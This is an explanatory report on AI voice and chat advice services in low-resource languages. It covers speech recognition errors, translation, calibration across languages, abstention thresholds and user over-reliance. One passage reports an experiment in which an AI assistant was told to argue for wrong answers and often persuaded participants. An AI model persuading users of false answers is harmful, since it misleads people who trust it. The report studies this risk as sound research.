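Telugu had twice the word error rate of Hindi but fewer harmful transcripts. Nobody checked GPT-4o's judgments against human experts', so the exact shares of harmful transcripts are uncertain. Still, word error rate is a poor guide to whether a service will understand its users, because it counts hearing "wheat" as "village" the same as getting a minor word wrong.

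*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) lists the farming words that speech recognition most often confused in FarmerChat recordings. The Hindi word for medicine or pesticide became "claim" 335 times, "fertilizer" became "food" 194 times, and "seed" became "in-between" 153 times. A dictionary can't fix these errors, because the wrong word is also a real word. Singh and colleagues used a language model to sort about 13,900 pairs of similar-sounding words, and it labeled 74% as having different meanings.

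A language model also judged how often the farmer's point survived speech recognition in recordings from a collection of about 100,000 Hindi questions that people had transcribed. One commercial system lost the point in 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest, and kept only part of it in another 11% to 12%. These results are much better than the first study's, but the recordings and the scoring were different, so it is unclear how much the software improved. The system kept the full point in 78% to 83% of recordings and at least part of it in 90% to 94%, so the 85% in the example above is realistic.

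Other people talking was a bigger problem than noise. In a separate set of about 2,700 recordings in Hindi, Telugu and Odia, about one in five had more than one speaker. The others were often relatives or advisers helping the farmer use the app, and the software mixed their words into the question. Singh and colleagues built processing steps that mainly isolated the farmer's voice. On the recordings with more than one speaker, these steps cut the word error rate of three commercial systems by 32% to 42%.

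FarmerChat's live service sends garbled transcripts to the model just as it sends good ones. Singh and colleagues have designed a check to flag doubtful words for crops, chemicals and doses, but have not yet tested it.

For many African languages, speech recognition is weaker still. *WaxalNet* (2026) reports word error rates on spontaneous speech in 19 languages for models trained further on each language. The rates were 11% for Luganda and 12% for Malagasy, but 69% for Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. The other 16 languages had rates between 21% and 45%.

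The amount of data does not fully explain the differences in error rates. *PazaBench* (2026), a November comparison covering 39 African languages, found some of the highest error rates in Arabic, which has far more data than most of the others. It attributes this partly to the Arabic script, since many of the systems were trained mainly on languages that use the Latin alphabet.

Public test scores can also be too optimistic. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) compared how models handled read speech and spontaneous speech, which is normally harder to transcribe. In Kinyarwanda and Swahili, some models did better on the spontaneous speech, probably because their developers had trained them on similar recordings. A service that picks a speech recognition model from a public ranking may therefore get worse results with its own callers.

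In health services, speech recognition can fail on medication names and even on one-word replies. General-purpose systems for Arabic often get more than 30% of the words in medication names wrong, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a clinical phone assistant. Software that handles several languages at once may transcribe the Spanish "sí" ("yes") as the English letter C, and the assistant may then record the wrong answer to a medical question.

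When a chatbot reads its answer aloud, poor synthetic speech can make a correct answer useless. *Edge-Based Speech Transcription and Synthesis for Kinyarwanda and Swahili Languages* (2025) cites earlier tests in which listeners rated a Kinyarwanda voice 2.3 out of 5 for naturalness and found about 87% of its samples at least partly intelligible. A Swahili voice scored 4.05. Newer voices may be better, but a service should still have native speakers check how its voice sounds, especially on numbers, dates and doses.

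### How good is the translation?

The best models now translate formal health information well, at least from English into some low-resource languages. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 leaflets on vaccines and cancer into eight languages and then back into English. Software scored how close the meaning was to the original, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.948 for the two low-resource languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, and 0.952 for the four high-resource languages.

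A model that translates a text and then translates it back might get a high score by making the same mistake in both directions. Anyaegbuna and colleagues checked this by having different models do the back-translation, and the average score barely changed. But when they compared the translations directly with professional ones, the low-resource languages scored somewhat lower than the others (0.837 against 0.879 on another automatic measure).

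These results don't show that a translated answer is safe. No bilingual clinician read the translations, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that their automatic scores can miss an invented dose or a "take" that has become "do not take". The leaflets were also public, so the models may have seen them and their professional translations in training. The study is relevant mainly to the step where a chatbot's answer is translated into the user's language. Users' questions are short and informal and must be translated in the other direction, which the study did not test. In Dinka and Kanuri, as noted earlier, models translating into English often invented content.

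Two programs that work well separately can also fail when combined. Digital Green and two partners collected 275 hours of Kikuyu speech from more than 500 farmers and used the 76 hours that passed their checks to train a speech recognition model. The model was the best available for Kikuyu at the time, but when they added translation into English, much less of the meaning survived.

Collis and colleagues suspect that the errors come from spelling. Kikuyu has no standard writing system, and people and programs mark certain vowels differently. A native reader can cope with the variation, but the translation models produced substantially different English depending on which marks the transcript contained.

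### Translate the question or answer it directly?

A service can avoid both translation steps if its model can read and write the user's language, but whether this improves the answers depends on the model. *VākQA* gives the clearest comparison, because Akkiraju and colleagues put the same Telugu questions to several models in different forms. The table shows average scores from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully correct), using the better of two speech recognition systems and the better of two translation systems.

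| Form of the question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 | 2.55 | 2.01 | 1.43 |
| The same text, machine-translated into English | 3.05 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 1.96 |
| Telugu transcript of the speech | 3.40 | 2.34 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| The transcript, machine-translated into English | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.13 | 1.79 |

Translation improved the answers of the three open-weight models, especially the smallest, but made Gemini's worse. The small models evidently contained information that they could use in English but not in Telugu. Even with translation, though, they scored well below Gemini working directly in Telugu. Gemini also graded the answers and may have favored its own, although its grades matched those of native speakers better than any other judge's did.

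Most of Gemini's drop in score came from poor machine translation. When people translated the questions, it scored 3.52, almost as high as in Telugu. Machine translation lowered scores most on questions about culture, where Gemini's average fell from 3.76 to 2.42 under the weaker of the two systems. Even a good translation can lose context, though. The Telugu question about "our country's first satellite" clearly referred to India, and Gemini correctly answered Aryabhata, but it answered Sputnik when asked in English.

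Translation into English also helps weaker models in other languages. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), machine translation raised a Llama model's accuracy from 18% to 51% on Romanian claims and from 25% to 64% on Greek ones, still below its 80% on material originally in English. A Qwen model gained only 4 to 8 points. Translation also restored performance in the Malay, Thai and Persian clinical tests described in the previous section. It may also improve a model's confidence estimates, as the next section discusses.

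Gooey.AI, which runs a platform for building chatbots, argues that the newest models often no longer need a separate translation step. Its *Low-Resource Language Evaluations* reports that African speech recognition models combined with GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 reached "85-96% accuracy" on spoken questions in Swahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda in December 2025. Responses took 4 to 10 seconds. Gooey.AI has an interest in the result, because it was a partner in two of the five AIEP groups and earns money when developers run such services, but it publishes its test setups so that others can rerun them.

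The percentages are based on similarity scores from 0 to 1, which GPT-5.1 gave after comparing each answer with an expert's English answer. A score of 0.88 therefore does not mean that 88% of the answers were right, and an answer with one dangerous mistake could still score well. The Kikuyu result is also lower than the headline suggests. *Kikuyu Audio to Text Benchmark* (2025), Gooey.AI's own page on that test, gives a top score of 0.78, from only 26 recordings.

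The system with that top score had no separate translation step, but it scored only slightly higher than one that did. The two systems also used different speech recognition and different language models, so the difference in scores may have nothing to do with translation. Gooey.AI's evidence supports trying direct answers in these three languages, but it does not show that they are better.

Results for other languages are weaker. The latest edition of *Low-Resource Language Evaluations* gives top scores of 0.71 for Hausa and Pashto, 0.59 for Nigerian Fulfulde and 0.55 for Igbo. An earlier edition gave Igbo a top score of about 0.7. The test or the scoring probably changed, since newer models are unlikely to have made the best result worse.

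Speed gives little reason to choose one approach over the other. Gooey.AI's *Building AI for Underrepresented Languages and Creators* reports that a Swahili service took 6.3 seconds on average with translation and 6.0 seconds without it.

Developers can also remove speech recognition by giving the recording straight to a model that accepts audio, which sometimes works better. In *VoxSumm* (2026), a test set in 24 languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro summarized and translated spoken news better from the audio than through a chain of separate steps. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, also found that using the audio directly worked better for noisy Korean questions, where a single wrong character in a transcript can change what the speaker asked. In Telugu, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.28 from audio, compared with 3.40 and 3.09 with the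 two speech recognition systems.

Working straight from audio fails badly for languages the model has barely learned to recognize. In Gooey.AI's April 2026 tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored close to zero on spoken Igbo by itself, but about 0.6 with separate speech recognition. The approach also leaves no transcript, which makes it harder for staff to tell why an answer was wrong.

Direct answers are a sensible starting point if a service can afford a leading model that handles the language well. A service limited to a small model will often do better with translation, if the translation software works for the language. The developer should test both approaches on recordings from real users, because the better choice can change with the model, the language and the translation software.

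### Dialect, mixed languages and local names

Developers train models on the standard form of a language, which people rarely speak. Much everyday speech in East Africa mixes Swahili with English or uses Sheng, a fast-changing urban slang. *Sauti Halisi* (O'Brian, 2026) reports that speech recognition and translation perform much worse on such speech, and that running one after the other makes the drop larger. O'Brian's project is training a single model to turn colloquial Swahili speech directly into English text. The same problem affects languages with plenty of data. Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not separate standard Arabic from dialects such as Moroccan or Egyptian, so their good Arabic scores may not apply to the Arabic many patients speak.

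Mixing in English does not always make a question harder for the language model. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) tested ways of rewriting factual questions before answering them. In one Assamese example, the model answered correctly after rewriting the question in a mix of Assamese and English, but not after only changing the script. Messages that mix languages may therefore cause more trouble in speech recognition and translation, where the software is often designed for one language at a time. The Hindi mushroom case began with an English word in a Hindi question.

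Local names for crops, pests and symptoms are difficult at every step. Speech recognition may replace an unfamiliar name with a common word, and translation software may have no English equivalent for it. Even if both steps preserve the name, the documents may use a different one. Collis and colleagues list better knowledge of such names among the improvements that farm services most need.

Automatic correction can make transcripts less accurate. Singh and colleagues tried repairing words that almost never appeared in their collection of about 100,000 farmers' questions, assuming that speech recognition had garbled them. The repairs made 14 transcripts from Gemini 3.7 Flash less accurate and only 6 more accurate. Gemini transcribes more of what people say than the other systems do, so an unfamiliar word in its transcripts is more often a real but rare one. A service can avoid guessing by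 asking the user what the word means, though this makes the call longer.

### Documents that exist only in English

A service may understand a question but lack suitable material to answer it. The AIEP groups each collected farming guides from research institutes, government agencies and international organizations. Most groups used dozens of sources, and some used more than 100. Most of the high-quality, current material was in English.

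Such a service still has to translate when it answers directly in Swahili. The software has to match a Swahili question to an English passage, and the model has to express that passage in Swahili. If the model gets a dose or a date wrong, staff have no separate English answer to compare with the Swahili one. Two of the AIEP partners, Viamo and Sahaj, built a multilingual search system so that they could also use Kenyan material written in Swahili.

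The documents may also lack the local detail farmers need. Collis and colleagues found that some left out important crops or gave advice that did not suit the region. A flawless translation of a planting calendar for another part of Kenya could still give the bean farmer in Embu the wrong date. Agronomists who know the area need to check and update the documents, and the AIEP groups found that this work continued throughout the project.

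## Does a model know when it is wrong in these languages?

A model's confidence is only a partial guide to whether its answer is right. Confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but the difference is smaller outside English and nearly disappears in languages where the model mostly guesses. A service that relies on confidence to catch errors therefore gets the least help in the languages where the model makes the most errors.

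According to Zhou and colleagues, Ahuja and colleagues showed in 2022 that two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, were poorly calibrated, especially in low-resource languages such as Swahili. In 2023, Krause and colleagues found that the calibration of models' stated confidence varied greatly between languages. *MlingConf* (2024) also found wide differences, but it covered only five languages and used machine-translated questions. The same year, Feng, Shi and colleagues reported in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* that abstention methods designed for English left performance gaps of up to 20.5% between high- and low-resource languages.

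### Eight model families in over 100 languages

Zhou and colleagues ran a much broader study, first posted in October 2025 and since revised. They tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from eight open-weight families on two sets of multiple-choice questions translated by people. MMMLU has exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele has reading comprehension questions in 122 language variants. The table shows the MMMLU results.

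| Model | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages | ECE, English | ECE, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 82.3% | 73.4% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| LLaMA3 | 80.4% | 64.1% | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 78.2% | 70.2% | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Aya | 74.7% | 68.3% | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Mistral | 73.8% | 63.7% | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Phi | 71.1% | 57.4% | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek | 66.2% | 57.1% | 9.1% | 26.2% |
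| Olmo3 | 64.7% | 56.4% | 28.7% | 27.2% |

AUROC was 6 to 16 points lower outside English for every model family, although for Olmo3 the difference could be due to chance. ECE was higher outside English for every family except Olmo3, which was poorly calibrated in English too. Most of the other 14 languages, including French, German and Japanese, have plenty of data, so the problem is not confined to low-resource languages.

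Some of these ECE figures don't fit the standard formula. Aya's average confidence on MMMLU was 76.9%, but it got only 48.8% of the answers right, a difference of 28 points. An ECE can't be smaller than that difference, yet the paper gives 24.4%. The calculation seems to have given every confidence group the same weight, however few answers it contained. That would also explain why Mistral, which got almost nothing right in Bengali, has an ECE there of almost exactly 50%. The increase in LLaMA3's ECE from 4.6% to 23.1% may therefore exaggerate the problem, and these figures are not comparable with ECEs from other studies. AUROC is safer to rely on here because it does not use confidence groups.

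### Too little confidence or too much

LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, where its confidence averaged 34.5% but it got 41.2% of the answers right. In English, the two figures were closer, at 58.8% and 61.2%. About 79% of its right answers outside English had a confidence below 50%, compared with 26% in English. Aya, by contrast, was overconfident in every language, including English.

A service that withheld answers below 50% confidence would withhold most of LLaMA3's correct answers outside English. With Aya, it would send out many wrong answers, which is more dangerous.

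Part of LLaMA3's underconfidence may come from how the team measured it. If the probabilities of the four answer letters added up to 100%, the highest would be at least 25%, but LLaMA3's confidence averaged 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. Some of the probability must have gone to other text. A model that is likely to start its reply with a word instead of a letter will get a low confidence score on this measure, even if it strongly favors one option.

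The Yoruba results show why ECE alone can mislead. LLaMA3 got 27.4% of the questions right and Aya 26.4%, when guessing would get 25%. Yet LLaMA3's ECE was 8% and Aya's was 30%. LLaMA3 scored better because its average confidence of 29.4% was about as low as its accuracy. That low confidence is a useful sign that LLaMA3 should not be answering in Yoruba at all, and Aya's confidence gives no such sign. But neither model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 58% and 61%.

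LLaMA3's results on Belebele show the same problem in more languages:

| Language | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 87.9% | 4.0% |
| German | 86.8% | 72.3% | 13.4% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 75.0% | 8.1% |
| Hausa | 45.2% | 67.1% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 36.5% | 59.3% | 5.1% |
| Somali | 35.2% | 59.0% | 3.9% |
| Wolof | 33.0% | 53.2% | 5.7% |
| West Central Oromo | 31.8% | 53.1% | 2.4% |

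LLaMA3 has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in Oromo than in English. But its accuracy in Oromo is close to chance, and its confidence there is almost useless for finding errors. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below chance. The same caution makes sense for languages where accuracy is just above chance.

### What might cause it

A model's confidence seems to be more reliable in languages with more training data. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages and Qwen3's covered 119, and the difference in ECE between English and other languages shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6. But Qwen3 also had twice as much training text overall and may have improved for other reasons. On Belebele, LLaMA3's AUROC tended to be higher in languages with more web pages (a rank correlation of 0.66).

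Zhou and colleagues attribute the two patterns to the developers' priorities. Meta mostly used English in LLaMA3's later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely. Aya's developers focused more on covering many languages than on calibration. This explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not retrain either model to test it.

LLaMA3 and Aya process text through 32 layers in sequence, and normally only the last one produces the probabilities. The team also applied the same final calculation to every layer, to see what probability each would have given to the model's eventual answer.

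In English, calibration improved all the way to the final layer. In nearly every other language, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 in Aya, and then got worse. The same pattern appeared in the other model families and in a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3, so a bigger model does not necessarily avoid it.

Earlier research suggests that a model's middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and that later layers turn it into words of a particular language. If training has fitted the last layers mainly to English, they could distort a confidence signal that was more reliable a few layers earlier. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

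### Temperature scaling and LACE

The usual way to correct confidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw score for each option by a number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over options j of exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of option i. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. For example, with two options at 90% and 10%, a T of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

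Using a single temperature T for all languages works poorly if the model's confidence is off by different amounts in each. Zhou and colleagues designed LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), which corrects confidence separately for each language. It finds the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer in that language and averages their probabilities. Temperature scaling or a similar method can then adjust the result. The table shows averages over the MMMLU languages.

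| Method | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer (the usual method) | 22.4% | 64.1% | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 23.4% | 64.1% | 15.4% | 68.3% |
| LACE | 6.0% | 72.9% | 11.4% | 68.4% |
| LACE with temperature scaling | 4.3% | 73.4% | 4.9% | 68.5% |

LACE made LLaMA3's confidence scores match its accuracy more closely and better separate right answers from wrong ones. For Aya, it improved only the match with accuracy. People running a service on Aya with LACE could estimate more accurately how many of its answers were wrong, but they would be no better at identifying which ones.

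LACE needs access to a model's layers, so a service can use it with an open-weight model but generally not with one it reaches over the internet. LACE also needs questions with known answers in each language, and the team used 1,000 per language. With 500, the method chose nearly the same layers, but with 100 the choices overlapped by only about half. Mistakes in detecting the user's language had little effect, since giving 20% of the questions the wrong language label raised LLaMA3's ECE only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

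Temperature scaling can work with fewer questions, though the benefit may be small. Du and colleagues tried it on 25 models that choose between fixed options. Average ECE in 13 languages other than English was 4.1% before correction and 3.8% with a temperature fitted on English. Fitting the temperature on 50 questions in the language being tested gave no improvement over the uncorrected model. ECE fell to 3.5% with 100 questions and to 2.9% with 500.

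### Training that raises confidence without accuracy

Developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot partly through instruction tuning, training it on examples of requests and good responses. Most of these examples are in high-resource languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects models in other languages. They tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on exam questions in up to 42 languages.

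The tuning data contained no Yoruba. After tuning, the models' confidence in Yoruba rose, but their accuracy stayed the same. An organization that tunes a model to make it more helpful could therefore make it more confident in its errors in languages missing from the tuning data.

The size of the effect varied by model and test. On the 42-language test, one dataset raised the average ECE of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, from 5% to 32%, while its accuracy rose from 33% to 37%. The ECEs of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose by only 1 to 5 points. On the other test, which has up to ten options per question, Mistral's average ECE fell slightly. These averages include English and other well-resourced languages, so they don't show how much calibration changed in the low-resource ones.

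Huang and colleagues recommend label smoothing, a small change to training. Normally, training pushes the model to give the correct label 100% probability. Label smoothing takes a fraction of that probability and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With four labels and a smoothing rate of 10%, the target becomes 92.5% for the correct label and 2.5% for each of the others, so training no longer rewards complete certainty.

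Label smoothing reduced average ECE in all 12 reported combinations of model, tuning dataset and test. Gemma's fell from 32% to 4%. Average accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points, and the method needed no data in low-resource languages. But only someone who trains the model can use it. A nonprofit tuning its own small model could add label smoothing with little extra effort, while a service that rents a commercial model has to correct the model's confidence afterwards.

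These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found the official instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B underconfident outside English. The two teams measured confidence differently. Huang and colleagues scored each possible answer and scaled the probabilities to add up to 100%, which excludes any probability the model gave to other text. Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on the measure, so a developer should test the confidence score the service will use.

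### Reasoning in English

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language they reason in affects how reliably their confidence indicates whether they are right. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. Prompting the models to reason in English, while leaving the questions in low-resource languages, substantially improved the estimates and closed the gap with high-resource languages.

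They conclude that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages and that problems begin when the models generate text in them. The layer results described above are consistent with this, since calibration got worse in the last layers before the output.

The method is easy to try because it takes only a change to the prompt. Unlike pivot translation, it avoids translation errors in the question, but the model still has to answer in the user's language and can make errors there. The method probably can't help much in a language such as Wolof, where some models' accuracy is close to chance and they may not understand the question. Results for English prompts also vary by language. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which English instructions beat instructions in the user's language in three of four languages.

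Alfarano and colleagues also found that methods based on the model's probabilities were best at estimating uncertainty for smaller models, while asking the model how sure it was worked better for larger ones. Asking is practical for services that use a large commercial model, because many providers return only text, without the probabilities. A service that switches from a large model to a small one to save money should test stated confidence again before relying on it.

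### Can a confidence estimator move between languages?

Labeled questions are scarce in most of these languages, so it would help if a developer could train a confidence estimator in one language and use it in another. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (*Shared Doubt*, 2026) tried this with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether the model's answer is right. They trained the probe on questions in French and used it unchanged in five other languages. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, wrote short answers instead of picking from a list.

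On one of the two question sets, the French probe's AUROC for Qwen3 was 82% in French and Spanish, 80% in Russian, 73% in Polish, 70% in English and 64% in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese reached 87% in that language, so the model's internal state contained a good signal that the French probe mostly missed. On the other question set, the French probe's AUROC stayed between 72% and 78% in all six languages.

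Across all language pairs, the probe was generally worse at separating right from wrong answers when the linguistic distance was greater. Its calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in both languages. If this pattern holds, a probe trained in a language where the model is usually right will probably give scores that are too high in a language where the model is usually wrong. This is the usual situation when moving from English to a low-resource language.

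None of the languages in *Shared Doubt* is low-resource, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect the probe to do worse in languages with less training data. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results from tests of three methods for detecting false answers on four models. In low-resource languages such as Bengali, the models' accuracy dropped sharply compared with English, but the detectors' accuracy often dropped several times less. The detectors did not work well in a new language unless they had some training examples in it, so a developer should collect at least some labeled questions in every language the service offers.

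### Choosing an abstention threshold

Many services use one confidence threshold for every language, but its effects can differ greatly between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. An advice service could use such a system to sort incoming messages by topic or urgency. The test used 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages, with 59 options and a threshold of 90%.

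OpenAI's gpt-6-luna passed the threshold on 59% of English requests but only 36% of Swahili and 27% of Javanese requests. At most 8.2% of accepted answers were wrong in any language on any of the three systems. The main problem was that many correct answers fell below the threshold. Among requests that gpt-6-luna classified correctly, 72% passed in English and 51% in Swahili.

A developer who checked only ECE would have missed this, because gpt-6-luna's ECE in every language was within 2 points of its ECE in English. Its lower confidence in Swahili partly reflected its lower accuracy, as it should in a well-calibrated model. But the gap remained when the team adjusted every language to the same accuracy.

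Translating the requests into English nearly removed the gap at this threshold. Swahili acceptance on gpt-6-luna rose from 36% to 58%, and the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. The requests had originally been in English, which might have made them easy to translate back, so the team also used 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. Among requests classified correctly in both versions, the human English translation passed the threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the original.

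Alternatively, a developer can set a separate threshold for each language. The developer collects questions with known answers, chooses a tolerable error rate for accepted answers, and finds the lowest threshold that meets it. Yao and colleagues first used this method on a small English sample with an error limit of 5%, which gave a threshold of 74%. When they applied that threshold to other questions, the error rate exceeded 5% in 12 of the 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian.

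Fitting a separate threshold for each language did not solve the problem. Even with about 500 labeled requests per language, the error rate on new requests exceeded the 5% limit about half the time. This is expected, because a threshold that only just meets the limit on one sample has about an even chance of missing it on the next.

A safer rule is to use a threshold only if the sample gives good evidence that the true error rate is within the limit. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 45 accepted answers in a row being right would be 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. So 45 accepted answers without an error give 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%. If one answer is wrong, the developer needs 77 accepted answers for the same confidence. For a limit of 1%, which may suit questions about doses better, the developer needs 230 without an error.

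These numbers count only answers above the threshold, so a system that accepts a third of its answers needs about three times as many labeled questions. The developer also can't try many thresholds and keep whichever passes, because one may pass by luck. Yao and colleagues started at the highest threshold, lowered it one step at a time and stopped at the first failure. With 300 labeled requests per language, this method found an acceptable threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's system and 55% for Perplexity's, but only 11% for gpt-6-luna. If no threshold passes, the service should not rely on confidence to decide which answers to send in that language.

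Separate thresholds also leave speakers of other languages with fewer automatic answers. When the team set each language's threshold to allow 5% errors, the share of requests the three systems accepted was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the other languages on average. No threshold can fix this, because the confidence scores are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in those languages.

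### Free-text advice and the largest models

Zhou and colleagues checked whether their multiple-choice results hold for written answers by having LLaMA3 answer short factual questions and school math problems. They estimated its confidence in four ways, including the average probability of the words it wrote and the confidence it stated. Averaged over the four methods, ECE on the factual questions was 18% in English and 35% in the other languages. On the math problems, it was 15% in English and 30% in the other languages.

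On multiple-choice questions, LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English. But when it wrote out its own answers to math problems in Bengali, it got only 14% right, and the confidence estimate based on word probabilities was off by 73 points. With so few correct answers, an error that large has to be mostly overconfidence. A model can assign a high probability to each word of a fluent but false answer, so word probabilities may be a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

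Stated confidence was also unreliable in the small models that Kyriakou and colleagues tested. Qwen3 8B answered only 12% to 26% of the questions correctly in Spanish, Russian and Japanese, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 57% to 72%. Underconfidence on multiple-choice questions is therefore no reason to expect a chatbot to be cautious.

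LLaMA3 was poorly calibrated outside English on both the math problems and the factual questions, but LACE helped less with the factual questions. It cut ECE outside English from 38% to 19% on the math problems and from 26% to 21% on the factual questions, and it made calibration in English slightly worse on both. Both studies also used answers of a few words or a single number. A reply about a child's fever may give the right dose and the wrong advice on when to go to a clinic, and one confidence score for the whole reply can't show which part is wrong.

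The results from Yao and colleagues are the most relevant to the largest current models, and they are mostly reassuring, since accepted answers were rarely wrong in any of the 51 languages. But the task was sorting requests to a voice assistant, which takes little specialist knowledge. With the same threshold of 90%, the error rate among accepted answers rose to 29% in Urdu when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another. None of these studies measured the confidence of a leading 2026 chatbot on written health, farming or legal advice in a low-resource language. A service that wants to rely on such a model's confidence will have to test it on its own users' questions.

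## Can users tell when an answer is wrong?

Users catch a wrong answer mostly when they already know the right one or soon see the result of following it. How an answer sounds is a much weaker guide to its accuracy. People generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, according to UC Irvine (2025), so a service can't rely on its users to catch errors that its own checks miss.

A voice message in a local language weakens most of the cues that a reader has:

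| Cue | Written answer | Voice message in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| Wording ("perhaps", "I think") | The user can reread it | Easy to miss, and translation may change its force |
| Fluency | Spelling mistakes and odd grammar stand out | Spelling disappears, and a smooth voice may cover awkward grammar |
| Source | The answer can include a link or document name | Usually missing, and the document may be in English |
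| Agreement with what the user knows | Available | Available |
| Second opinion | The user can search for the text or forward it | The user usually has to find a person to ask |

Most of the experiments below used written answers, so it is unclear how much harder errors are to notice in speech. A patient would notice the garbled text that some small models produced in the Hausa study, but would not get that warning from a stronger model that makes mistakes in good Hausa.

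### Learning from experience

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether regular users learn how far to trust a chatbot. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the main comparison, the adviser was an AI assistant that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one.

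When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they did not learn which assistant to trust. The assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

The researchers chose questions that people find hard and told the assistant to argue for false answers, so ordinary chatbot errors may be less persuasive. But feedback on real advice is often slow and unclear. A tuberculosis patient who stops treatment early may feel well for some time, and a farmer with a poor harvest can't easily tell whether the planting date or the weather was to blame.

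People do better on familiar health problems, though many still miss errors. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as heartburn and chest pain to 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Between 11% and 36% judged each piece of wrong advice accurate. A tentative tone made little difference to how they saw the chatbot. No clinician checked which advice was right, so the exact figures are uncertain.

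### Expressions of doubt in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, COLM 2025) is the main study of how people interpret a model's expressions of doubt in different languages. It covers English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. All five are high-resource languages, so the results can only suggest what might happen in Hausa or Telugu.

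The team gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in each language. The prompts included examples of certain and uncertain wording, because models rarely express their confidence unless prompted. Native-level speakers then rated the wording of GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong, and software trained on their ratings did the same for Llama.

GPT-4o broadly followed each language's norms for expressing certainty. It used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, and strong ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% in English.

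To measure reliance, the team recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each language except Mandarin, in which the models had produced too few weak expressions. Each participant saw hard geography questions in English and the other language, each with only the start of a reply, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
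|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk with GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated risk with Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

The estimated risk is the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong multiplied by the chance that a person relies on strong wording. Nobody measured this risk directly. The participants never saw a full answer, and the two probabilities come from different sets of questions.

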